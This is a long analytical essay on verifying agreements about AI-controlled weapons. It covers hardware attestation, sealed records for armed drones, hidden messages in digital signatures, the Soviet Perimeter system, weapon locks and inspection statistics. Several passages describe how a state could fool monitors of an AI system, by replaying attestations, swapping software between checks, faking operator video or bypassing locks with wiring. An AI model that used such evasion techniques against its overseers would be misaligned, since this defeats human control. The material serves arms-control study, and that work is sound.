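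Someone other than A should therefore control at least one sensor. It can't be B, because B could withhold confirmation during its own attack. A neutral state could supply satellite warnings, but A would then depend on a foreign state and on a radio link that B might jam.

The network that monitors the nuclear test ban avoids much of this problem because a large underground explosion shakes the ground at stations in many countries, so no single host could convincingly fake one by tampering with its own station. A conventional missile hitting A's coast would leave a much weaker trace, and the launchers might have only minutes to wait for confirmation.

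Extra sensors at the coast would not reveal that A staged the attack on its own beach, since the impact was real. The joint board could also require proof that the missile came from B's territory. This would defeat the trick unless A could launch from there, but it would stop A from responding to a missile from one of B's submarines.

### Agreeing on the settings

Volkswagen's cheat depended on settings as well as code. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, wrote the code and that carmakers enabled it by choosing particular values. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the cars had a second set of values, intended only for certification tests. The code's label suggested that it controlled engine noise.

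B should therefore insist that attestation cover the settings listed in the manifest. Camargo proposes a signed, timestamped statement with separate hashes of the weights, the run-time adjustments, the sampling settings and the code, along with a log of every change. If A lowered a threshold, B would learn that the setting had changed but not its value, which A would want to keep secret.

The two states could instead agree in advance on a range for each setting. The joint board would check the actual value and report only whether it was allowed. For example, A might choose any threshold between 0.99 and 0.9999, but it could change the launchers' location only during a joint visit. The board could also block any order to fire until the system had been running for 24 hours. This would make it harder for A to switch on the launchers in the middle of a fight it had provoked. But if B's attack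 cut the power, the launchers would be useless for a day after they restarted.

Settings that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Even if B tests only the lowest and highest values of each setting, ten settings have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. B should press for as few adjustable settings as A can accept.

### Comparing records after an incident

Both states could also keep signed, sealed logs of their sensor readings and settings, which neither could later edit, and compare them after an incident. If A's log shows a missile leaving one of B's bases at 14:03, but B's log and a neutral satellite show no launch, investigators could check whether A's radar had picked up a reflection or whether its readings matched those a jammer would produce.

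This would be most useful after a small incident, such as a single launcher firing at one ship, when both governments still want to avoid a war. Fujimoto and Benz note that states usually resolve misunderstandings by discussing evidence until they agree on an explanation, and that AI failures are hard to explain convincingly. With a signed record of the inputs and settings, A and B could rerun the decision together and check whether the policy had responded to a false reading or mishandled an accurate one.

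## Weapons in the field: sealed records for armed drones

State B could send a challenge by cable to a launcher on the coast and get an answer within a second, but it can't do this with State A's submarines or with a drone on patrol. An enemy can jam a radio link, and a submarine that transmits may give away its position. Some of A's weapons may also be air-gapped, meaning their computers aren't connected to any outside network. If A opened a connection for B's challenges, attackers could use it too.

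A could install a one-way link that sends reports out and lets nothing in. But the link would also block B's challenges, and A would still have to be sure that the outgoing reports contained only what it had agreed to send. The American seismometers meant for Soviet soil raised the same problem.

### Data the host can read but not forge

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much less if the bomb explodes in a cavity. To detect such tests, monitors need seismic stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989). In a country as large as the Soviet Union, that means stations inside its borders. Sandia built one, the National Seismic Station, in less than 18 months in the late 1970s. Sandia designed it to run without staff, so nobody would be there to stop the host from altering the data.

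Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with a 48-bit message. The sender adds 16 zeros and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts the result and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. If the host makes up an encrypted message, it has a one in 65,536 chance of being accepted.

The host also has to be able to read the data. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, a host that had the key in advance could forge readings, so it has to let each message leave unread and wait for the key. Two-key encryption removes the wait, because the station keeps the encryption key and the host gets only the decryption key.

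Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key authentication, which also uses two keys, at all critical stations of the test-ban network. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes two further protections, a locked vault or cabinet with a switch that reports intruders, and analysts who compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. B could copy the vault and the switch but not the comparison, because a drone over the sea has no network of other stations that recorded the same event.

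### Messages hidden in signatures

In 1978, the United States considered letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. As ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes the plan, trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying dummies. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, and a Soviet-built module would authenticate the result. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the discovery of a new kind of leak to this plan.

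Simmons realised that the module could hide extra information in its answers. Ten bits can identify one silo in 1,000, so a very small leak could have shown the Soviets where to aim. According to ScienceBlogs, the National Security Agency thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent. Simmons recalled that the government dropped the plan because of its cost. Some of the background is uncertain, since a reader of the blog doubted that the arms treaty of the time limited Minuteman missiles as Simmons remembered.

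Simmons called the leak a subliminal channel. In the simplest version, the sender has two secret encryption keys, and the host's decryption key works for both. The host decrypts the message and finds only "missile present". The receiver encrypts "missile present" with each secret key and learns one extra bit by seeing which result matches the encrypted message that arrived.

Digital signatures can hide much more, because many signature methods use a new random number each time and the signer can put a message in its place. In the ElGamal method, the signer has a secret key *u* and picks a random number *r*. Everyone knows two other numbers, *p* and *w*. The signature on a message *m* is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*, where

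*x* = *w*ʳ mod *p*, and *m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

"Mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. Take *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 6, and suppose a device signs the message 9 and hides the number 3 in the signature by using it as *r*. Then *x* is 5³ mod 23, or 10, and *y* is 5, because 6 × 10 + 3 × 5 = 75, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 22. Anyone can confirm that 10 and 5 are a valid signature on 9. Someone who knows *u* can also solve the second equation for *r* and recover the 3.

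Real keys are far longer. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature methods could carry a couple of hundred bits per signature. About 50 bits are enough to specify a position anywhere on Earth to within a metre or so.

The receiver has to know the signer's secret key, and B would know it if B had built the signing device. Even if A read every report from such a device and confirmed that it was accurate, the reports could still reveal a submarine's location to B. A therefore has good reason to distrust any signing device from B, including a recorder that only sends signed hashes.

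Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposes that the host add its own randomness. The device first commits to a random number, then the host supplies another, and the device must sign using the product of the two. The device can't steer the product towards a hidden message because it chose its number first. Desmedt concedes that this is less practical than a related method for authenticating messages without a signature. A device could also hide information in the timing of its reports, for example by sending one a few milliseconds late. A could hold each report and release it on a fixed schedule, though a submarine's crew could do this only when it was safe to transmit.

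It's simpler for A to send only the hash of a file that A also holds. Hashing involves no randomness, so A can recompute the hash and confirm every bit before sending it.

### One disputed strike, step by step

In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recounts that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. A record that neither side could edit might have shown whether a human gave the order.

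Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a sealed record for a treaty that would require a human to decide on every attack. Because inspecting the software in advance proves little, an international organisation would use the record to check afterwards who had ordered a particular attack.

Suppose A also flies armed drones and promises that an officer orders every attack. One afternoon, a drone hits B's patrol boat, and B claims that the drone chose the target itself. The scheme would work like this:

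1. Before the flight, A registers the drone with the organisation. The drone and the operator's console each carry a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to everyone. The operator and the commander each have a physical key, and the drone's weapons don't work without them.
2. At 14:06:02, the operator orders the attack. The console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the codes of both officers. The console's glass box hashes this record and stores the hash with the time of the order.
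3. At 14:06:09, the drone fires. Its own glass box detects the launch and stores the time with a hash of the drone's data.
4. The console then sends its hash and time to the drone, whose box stores them too. This shows that the two were in contact around the time of the attack.
5. A keeps the recordings. The organisation collects the hashes at its next inspection or through a secure link.
6. Eight months later, the organisation asks for the recordings. It hashes them again, compares the results with the stored hashes, and checks that the order came before the shot.

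If A has edited one frame of the video, the hash won't match. If the drone's box contains a launch but no earlier order from a console, B's accusation looks much stronger.

Altmann repeated the proposal in 2024 and expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, before a record is opened. By then, the recordings should no longer help B in the fighting. The organisation could also pick attacks to check at random, without waiting for a complaint. Altmann rejects live monitoring because it would intrude on operations and could give an enemy useful information. The extra equipment should cost little, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

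Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That's true of the hashes, but the times would show when A had attacked and how often.

For A's published launch policy, the organisation could open the same kind of sealed record and rerun the decision.

### What A could falsify before the hash

The hash protects a record only from the moment the glass box computes it, so A would want to cheat before then. A could let the drone choose the target and have software at the console issue the order with an officer's code. The drone would wait for the order before firing, so the recorded times would all be in the right sequence.

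The video is supposed to expose this, because it shows the operator's hands. In 2013, a convincing fake would have been hard to produce in seconds, but AI could now generate one. The video could also be genuine but show an officer who presses the button whenever a light comes on, without making a real decision. Gubrud and Altmann anticipated this second problem. They wanted the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and they criticised American rules for leaving unclear what an operator has to do to "select" a target.

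A could also tamper with the glass box between inspections, set its clock wrong, or attack with a drone that it never registered. If B saw the strike, it could give the organisation the time and place, and A would have to explain why no hash matched. But if the strike left no witnesses, the missing record might go unnoticed.

Weapons that destroy themselves on impact are harder to cover, because the glass box is lost with them. Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. To cheat, A would then need to feed false data to only one box, in a building it controls. Altmann says the rules for these weapons still need work and researchers should systematically study cheating.

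The scheme does make cheating less useful. Armed forces want autonomous weapons mainly because they react faster than people and can work without a communications link. To produce a believable record, A's drone has to stay in contact with a console and wait about as long as a human would take to decide, so it would lose much of that advantage.

### Evidence that A doesn't supply

B can also look for signs that don't depend on A's records. Kallenborn proposes measuring how fast a weapon reacts, since a response far quicker than any human's suggests that a computer is in control. A large number of drones is another sign, because a few operators can't steer hundreds individually. But A could have programmed the drones to follow fixed routes, which requires no decisions about targets, so B should also watch whether they adapt to events. Altmann would treat both signs as grounds for opening the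 records.

Wreckage may provide more evidence. Ukraine and Russia have fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many, and investigators can search crashed drones for flight logs, images and video. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted alone. Kallenborn also thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but this seems too confident for small drones. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, points out that ordinary processors can also run AI programs, though often more slowly, and may be enough for a lightweight drone.

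If B recovered the drone's memory, it could hash the program and compare the hash with A's manifest. That would be the most direct evidence B could get from a weapon in the field. But military drones may have encryption and self-destruct functions that could prevent B from doing this.

Engineers call this kind of protection anti-tamper technology. Mittelsteadt quotes the US Department of Defense's aim of making the software so slow and expensive to alter or exploit that a new generation has replaced the technology by the time anyone succeeds. One method encrypts the software and decrypts it only when the system is in use. Another, obfuscation, scrambles a program so that it still works but people can't understand it. According to Mittelsteadt, the US military research agency DARPA estimated that the best existing obfuscation took about a day to break.

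Inspectors could also use some of these methods. They could keep a copy of A's obfuscated program and compare it with the program they find at the next visit, without learning exactly how it works. Hashing allows the same comparison and reveals less. Either way, B would need anti-tamper technology to do something harder than protect a captured drone, because the attacker would be A, which has the weapon for its whole service life and probably designed the protection.

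### Two monitors inside the weapon

Mittelsteadt proposes two devices that could keep checking a weapon after inspectors leave. Both were theoretical when Mittelsteadt's report came out. The first would hash the weapon's software from time to time and broadcast the result.

The main technical risk in the report is that somebody might break the hash function, which it describes as immensely improbable. A has easier ways to cheat. As with attestation, it could run another program beside a clean copy, or swap the software between broadcasts. It could also replay an old broadcast, because B can't send a new random number to a submerged submarine at any time it chooses. If B handed over a list of numbers before the submarine sailed, A could compute all the answers in port. The device would need its own clock and signing key, and A would have the whole patrol to attack both. A's navy would also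 object to broadcasting.

The second device would be a sensor that monitors radio waves from the electronics. Computers give off faint radio waves as they run, known as Van Eck radiation, and the pattern depends on the instructions being run. After an inspection, the sensor would learn the patterns that the approved software produces, then raise an alarm whenever it detected an unfamiliar one. The sensor wouldn't need access to the code, so A might find it easier to accept.

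Mittelsteadt describes DARPA-funded research on nearly the same idea, in which researchers detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. Mittelsteadt concludes that a similar sensor could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt", but the report's own caveats make that hard to accept. Chips emit different patterns as they wear out, and power lines and radar jammers could disturb the readings. Neural networks process such varied data that their normal patterns may be hard to establish, and those patterns would change if a network kept learning. Mittelsteadt asks engineers to study these problems before anyone relies on the sensor.

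The 99% figure also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the sensors check each of A's 1,000 launchers once an hour and raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. B would get 24 false alarms a day and would soon stop treating alarms as signs of an attack.

This sensor would struggle to detect two of A's possible cheats. If A changed only the weights or the firing threshold, the computer would run almost the same instructions on different numbers, so the pattern might hardly change. If A hid a separate launch program that stayed idle until the day of the war, the program would give off almost nothing before then, and the sensor might recognise it only as the missiles were leaving.

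### What each kind of check can prevent

B could try to get reports while a weapon is in the field, inspect it when it returns, or open a sealed record later.

| Check | When B could learn of a violation | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Live report | Before or during the attack | The attack itself, if B or a joint device can act in time |
| Inspection at base | After the mission | Another mission with the same software |
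| Sealed record | Months after the attack | Later violations, if A fears exposure |

Only a live report gives B a chance to stop a first strike, but it's the check that A's submarines and drones are least able to provide. B also couldn't treat every missed report as the start of a war, because a submarine might stay silent to hide from B's ships.

Inspections at base avoid the radio link, but A could load a forbidden policy on the second day of a 60-day patrol and restore the published one on the last day, so inspectors would find the right hash. To catch this, a sealed recorder on board would have to log every program the weapon loaded and keep the log through restarts. Inspectors also can't examine an expendable drone that never returns.

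With sealed records, A gains from cheating before it faces any penalty. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, A gets 3 if both sides are honest and 5 if it alone cheats, so the expected penalty must be at least 2 to deter cheating. If a first strike is worth 100 to A because it settles the war, the expected penalty must be at least 97, and B may no longer be able to impose one. A sealed record therefore can't be relied on to deter a first strike by the 1,000 launchers.

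Sealed records suit armed drones much better. A country that used autonomy to gain speed would use it in hundreds or thousands of small attacks. As with recomputation, opening a random 1% of the records would probably expose a country that cheated this often, provided each record showed whether a human had decided to attack. No single attack would decide the war, so B would still be able to respond. A and B could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic.

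## Proving that no second system commands the forces

The checks so far cover only the system State A has disclosed. A's launchers might also accept commands from a second computer, or from a general giving orders by telephone. The Soviet Union's second system for launching its missiles, called Perimeter, was in place for about eight years before the public heard of it.

Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would kill their leaders before anyone could order a response. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how Perimeter would send the order without them:

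1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message activates the station and includes part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station checks whether contact with the general staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station puts together a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it to sites as far as 600 miles away.
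4. Communications rockets at those sites take off and broadcast the order for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. The missiles then launch without any help from their crews.

In a Soviet rehearsal on November 13, 1984, a communications rocket transmitted a launch order to a second missile, which launched 40 minutes after the first. American intelligence tracked both, but the test looked unremarkable.

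Perimeter went on duty in 1985, according to David Hoffman's obituary of Valery Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012). Yarynich, the colonel who had got the system working, cautiously shared details with Blair in the early 1990s, and Blair published them in October 1993. Yarynich thought keeping Perimeter secret had been stupid, because it could deter only an enemy that knew about it.

Sources disagree about how automatic the system was. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that machines did the rest. Hoffman gives the team more responsibility. In an interview on Daily Kos (2009), he describes three or four officers in a buried concrete globe with a checklist. The officers had the power to launch if the leadership had switched the system on, the lines to the commanders were dead and there was evidence of nuclear strikes.

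Soviet insiders contradicted each other about whether sensors alone could trigger a launch. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that one general said the Soviets had stopped developing such a trigger because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other insiders said that it was in place but would be switched on only in a crisis. In an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed such a trigger, but that the head of the general staff had rejected the design and it "was never realized".

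The best-supported account is that Perimeter existed and was largely automatic, but that a few officers had to act before it could launch. It remains unclear how much choice they had.

### Why B shouldn't look for a hidden copy

B has almost no chance of finding a second copy of the policy, or a different policy that A has kept secret, by searching A's territory. A network with 100 million weights takes up about 200 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on a memory card, and A can copy it in seconds. Mittelsteadt also points out that AI runs invisibly and that no standard set of components reveals its presence.

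*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists finding undeclared computing as a goal, but only for projects big enough to need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A computer that controls one launcher needs neither. The second system might not use AI at all, since a timer and a radio receiver would be enough to start a war.

B has a better chance of finding a second system at the missile, because an electric current has to reach the igniter before the missile can launch, whoever or whatever gives the order. The 1,000 launchers are large, and B can ask to see their wiring.

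### Zones inside an armed drone

Mittelsteadt applies this idea to a drone that must not attack without a human decision. The proposal divides the drone into two kinds of zone and has inspectors examine only the parts that can fire a weapon. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of the drone's software, because any unread part could contain an AI that controlled the weapons, but few armed forces would agree to that.

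A quarantine zone, which might contain the fuel management system, the operating system or a classified sensor, stays secret, and inspectors assume that it contains an AI. They can examine a verification zone, which for this drone would be the subsystem that releases weapons. They check that subsystem for AI and then trace every input back to its source. The drone passes if instructions to fire can come only from a human operator, through parts that inspectors have also examined. It fails if a quarantine zone can send such an instruction, even if nobody has found an AI there.

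The drone's designers can separate the zones physically by leaving out any connection between them. They can also connect the zones through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. One type, which Mittelsteadt calls a "centaur checkpoint", could let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block it from sending a command to fire.

That last arrangement could still leave too much to the AI. An officer might authorise an attack on a radar station while the AI supplies the coordinates of a barracks, so the checkpoint would have to confirm that the coordinates match the ones the officer saw.

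The operating system is a bigger problem. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep it secret, so inspectors would have to treat it as a black box. An operating system usually controls the memory of every program that runs under it. If the checkpoint is one of those programs, the operating system could rewrite it after the inspectors leave. A checkpoint therefore needs its own processor and memory, like those on the circuit board that A and B designed together.

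Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems in current weapons are often too interconnected to divide this way, and that forcing every instruction through one point could slow a weapon down. States would probably have to introduce the zones gradually, as they built new weapons. Opening up part of the software also makes it easier to hack.

Mittelsteadt's inspectors trace a weapon's wiring to confirm that no AI can fire it. B would trace the wiring of A's launchers in the same way, but to confirm that the disclosed AI has exclusive control, meaning that nothing else can fire them.

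### Locks on weapons

States have put locks on their weapons before. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. These locks stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, and their main purpose was to keep an ally's soldiers, a thief or a rogue officer from using it. Later versions disabled themselves after too many wrong codes, and designers put them deep inside the weapon so that a thief couldn't wire around them.

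The Soviet Union at first used a simpler method. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), early Soviet missiles stood on duty without their warheads, which a separate directorate held.

Neither method would stop the state that owns the weapon. Blair noted that the American and Russian armed forces already had all the codes they needed to launch an all-out attack, contrary to the widespread belief that they had to get them from their presidents. The locks on Soviet missiles wouldn't have stopped Perimeter either, because it sent out the unlock codes with the launch order. A former American launch officer claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies.

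B therefore needs to know who can open the lock as well as whether the lock works. A can't hold the code, because A is the suspect. B can't hold it either, because B could then disable the missiles before attacking. The code should exist only inside the launcher, where neither state can read it. The two states could set up each launcher like this:

1. During a joint visit, the launcher's attested computer creates a signing key. Engineers from both states store the matching public key on the joint board, and nobody can change it later without signatures from both states.
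2. The board and a lock inside the missile agree on a secret code, which neither device ever displays.
3. When the policy decides to fire, the computer signs an order that contains the launcher's number, the target, the time and a serial number.
4. The board checks the signature, rejects any old or repeated order, and runs the blocking program.
5. If the order passes, the board sends the secret code to the lock, which connects the igniter.

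The lock has to be inside the missile, because if the board only switched on a current to the igniter, a soldier could disconnect the board and power the igniter with a battery.

### Replaced controllers

A's simplest attack is to replace the board with one that carries out orders from headquarters. The new board wouldn't have the secret code, so A would also have to extract the code from the old board or replace the lock. A builds the missiles, so its engineers can do this in a workshop. The emission sensors that Mittelsteadt proposed might not detect a bypass made of plain wire, because a wire doesn't run a program.

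B's main defence is to open launchers at random and compare the boards, locks and wiring with the agreed design. If A has altered 50 of the 1,000 launchers and B inspects 45, B has about a 91% chance of finding at least one. If A has altered only one, B's chance of finding it is 4.5%. The last column uses the 98% standard that applies when a first strike would settle the war.

| Altered launchers | Chance that 45 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 98% chance |
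|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 74 |
| 10 | 37% | 323 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 980 |

These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise an altered launcher, that A can't restore one before they arrive, and that B makes all 45 inspections while the alterations are in place. If B spreads 45 visits over a year and A alters 50 launchers one week before the attack, B will average less than one visit that week, and its chance of finding an altered launcher falls from 91% to about 4%. B would do better to arrive at many sites on the same day, without notice. A would then have to admit dozens of foreign teams at once, which could look like preparation for an attack.

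### Undeclared launchers

Random inspection also fails if A builds a 1,001st launcher and leaves it off the list. B could inspect all 1,000 declared launchers and never see it, so B needs other evidence that the list is complete.

This problem arose with missiles under the INF Treaty. In 1990, East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviets hadn't declared these missiles, and argued that they had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty. American inspectors had been visiting Soviet missile bases since 1988, but these missiles weren't at any of those bases.

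A should therefore give every missile and launcher a serial number and tell B where each one is. If one of B's satellites photographs a launcher at an unlisted site, A has broken the agreement, whatever software the launcher runs. B could also count missiles as A makes them. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

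B can also check whether A's figures agree with each other. Suppose A declares 1,000 launchers and 50 spare missiles, but the factory's records show that it bought 1,200 igniters. A has to explain the other 150. Nuclear inspectors found a false declaration in a similar way in 1992, when North Korea said it had separated plutonium once but the inspectors' samples pointed to several occasions.

This works for launchers because they are large, and A has to buy parts for them and train crews. It works less well if A can hide missiles in ordinary shipping containers, and some arms companies already offer missiles packaged this way. If the agreement covers only coastal launchers, A can also still strike first with other forces, such as bombers.

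### Manual firing

An officer with a key is easier to stop than a second computer, provided the lock is inside the missile and every manual firing circuit ends at that lock. B's inspectors would look for cables that bypass the lock and for a switch that opens it during maintenance. Maintenance crews need to test the igniter circuit, but A could give them a dummy igniter so that they never need a tool that could fire a real missile.

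The officer could also leave the lock alone and deceive the policy, for example by sending it a forged radar track. No lock can guarantee honest inputs, but this one does force A to go through the published policy and the conditions in the blocking program.

### The human override

A's generals will want a way to override the policy. Some overrides are harmless to B, such as one that only lets an officer stop a launch. A's forces may then fire less often than the published policy allows, but the promise never to fire first still holds. A can list this veto in the manifest as part of the disclosed procedure.

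An override that lets an officer fire is very different, because A's president can then ignore the policy. Even if B has proved what the policy will do, it must again rely on the president's word. B also can't tell in advance whether A would use the override only in an emergency.

A still has strong reasons to keep a second system. The policy might not recognise a new kind of attack, or B might find a way to blind the radars it relies on. The blocking program prevents A from firing until something hits A's territory, so A couldn't fire at an approaching invasion fleet that hadn't yet attacked. Without a second system, a program written years earlier would determine whether the country was defended. Few governments would agree to that, and voters and courts might not let them.

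The risk is greater if A gives up the veto too. Every launcher runs the same policy, so one false reading could set off all 1,000. If the chance of this were 1% each year, the chance over 20 years would be about 18%. RAND lists three main routes to an accidental nuclear war: Perimeter falsely indicating an attack, an early-warning false alarm, and a conventional conflict that escalates.

Better engineering can't settle whether A should accept exclusive control or keep an emergency override. The case for exclusive control is that a promise with an exception for emergencies is weakest in a crisis, when B most needs to rely on it. A believable promise also benefits A, because it gives B less reason to attack first out of fear. The case for the override is that A's leaders remain responsible for their citizens' lives and can't foresee every situation they will face.

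A could compromise by requiring both the policy and an officer to approve every launch. This keeps a human involved, and it can't make a first strike easier. But B could then prevent retaliation by killing the officers or cutting their communications. The Soviets built Perimeter because they feared this. For the same reason, the United States gave military commanders advance authority to retaliate, which Blair describes as an American version of the doomsday machine. A could likewise spread the authority among many officers, so that B would be unlikely to reach them all.

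A could also keep an override that takes effect only after a delay. The joint board would announce the request to B, wait 72 hours and then let A's officers fire without the policy. States have accepted similar delays in treaties such as the INF Treaty, which allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice. The delay would make the override useless for a surprise attack and nearly useless for an urgent defence. B might also treat the announcement as the start of a war and attack during the 72 hours.

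A veto plus a delayed override seems the best arrangement for these launchers, mainly because A could keep other weapons for emergencies. A state whose entire defence depended on the policy would find this arrangement much harder to accept.

### What people might reveal

Installing a second command system takes people, and some of them may reveal it. The whistleblower, interview and intelligence layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rely on this. Baker and colleagues think these layers could be ready soonest, because states have used similar methods before and don't have to invent any hardware, but are unsure how well the layers would work.

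A whistleblower programme would give A's engineers a confidential way to report a violation to B or an international body. Its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 92% if A needs 500 people to alter its launchers, but about 2.5% if it needs only five. The first figure is probably too high, because it assumes people decide independently, and one public arrest could deter everyone from reporting.

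Whistleblowers also need protection from their own government, which is hard to secure if that government is cheating. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. The history of Perimeter is also discouraging, because many people must have worked on it, yet the public learned about it only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

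Interviewers look for inconsistencies between accounts. Hines and colleagues tried to question each Soviet insider away from coworkers, so that people wouldn't intimidate each other or adjust their stories to match. If coworkers had to be present, the interviewers tried to return later and repeat one or two key questions in private. They interviewed some of the best-informed people several times over three or four years. Even so, the interviews didn't settle whether the automatic trigger had ever entered service. The people interviewed were mostly retired officials from a state that was collapsing or had already gone, whereas A's engineers would still work for A and might have rehearsed their answers.

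B can gather intelligence without A's permission, for example by intercepting messages, recruiting agents or hacking computers. But the 1984 test shows that an agency can watch a secret system operate without understanding what it is. B may also be unable to show its evidence to other states without exposing an agent, and A can dismiss an accusation made without proof.

The agreement should let B demand to see particular launchers at short notice, so that it can act on tips. If an engineer reports that A has altered one launcher and gives its number, B can go straight to it, whereas 45 random inspections would have had a 4.5% chance of finding it. A could refuse to let the inspectors in, but B would then have good reason to stop relying on the published policy.

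## Hardware at a neutral site or under joint guard

A weakness of most of the checks so far is that State A is alone with the machine after State B's inspectors leave. The two states could instead keep the computer that runs the launch policy somewhere State A can't touch it without someone else present. The United States and Russia have tried something like this twice, once with a plutonium storage building and once with aircraft.

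### The plutonium store at Mayak

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian officials said that a lack of secure storage might hold up the dismantling of warheads. The United States agreed to help build a store at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, for up to 50 tons of weapons plutonium. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the monitoring that negotiators had drafted by then:

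- Russia would remove nothing, except in an emergency, until the two countries had agreed how to show that the material wouldn't go back into weapons.
- American monitors would visit six times a year and copy data from the sensors that the Russians used to identify, scan and track each arriving container.
- Each year the monitors could pick up to 120 storage shafts at random, compare the containers' tags with the store's records, and scan one container from each shaft.

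A year's sample of 120 shafts was about 4% of the roughly 3,000 total. If Russia had emptied 30 shafts, the sample would have had about a 71% chance of including at least one of them. By GAO's figures, those 30 shafts could have held enough plutonium for about 60 weapons.

Russia planned to reshape every piece of the plutonium before shipping it to Mayak, and refused to allow measurements at the reshaping plant. The Americans could therefore have confirmed that the plutonium was weapons-grade, but not that it came from dismantled warheads. Similarly, guards at a data centre would not solve B's problem of forged radar data.

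The store did open, but accounts differ on the date and the monitoring. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* dates the opening to 2006 and reports that the governments had by then resolved their disagreements over transparency and access. Podvig's *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (2009) gives July 2007 and adds that the governments were still negotiating transparency measures in May 2009. Podvig's account is more specific, and there seems to be no public record of American inspectors choosing their 120 shafts. The store holds about 25 tons of plutonium, according to NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024). A separate agreement committed each country to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium. Russia suspended it in 2016 and has since withdrawn, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Putin withdraws from US plutonium agreement*.

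The Americans had weakened their own position by agreeing to fund construction in 1993, before negotiating detailed access. Those negotiations didn't start until October 1997. Russian politics also made agreement harder. *Excess plutonium problems* (2005) describes parliamentary deputies who thought the site was open to attack, and rumours that the United States was taking control of Russia's nuclear forces. Such a rumour would be much easier to believe if B's guards stood beside the computer that commands A's missiles.

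A uranium deal from the same period went far better. In 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 tons of Russian weapons uranium, diluted into power-station fuel. Diakov (2012), in *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium*, explains that American instruments continuously monitored three pipes at the blending plants: one for the weapons uranium, one for the diluting material, and one for the product. American inspectors visited the plants that cut up weapon parts, and Russian inspectors visited American fuel plants. By the end of 2011, Russia had diluted about 442 tons. The money probably helped, because Russia was paid for each shipment and the United States could stop buying.

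### Shared aircraft under Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed planes with cameras over each other's territory, and no state could declare a military base off limits. Members made more than 1,500 flights, according to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

The Open Skies rules let rivals share an aircraft that neither fully trusted. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) describes camera-window covers that crews could remove only on the ground. Inspectors checked the covers at each stop to make sure nobody had filmed on the way, and also checked the software that converted the raw data into a shared format. People from the observed state flew on board, and the cameras could show no detail finer than 30 centimetres.

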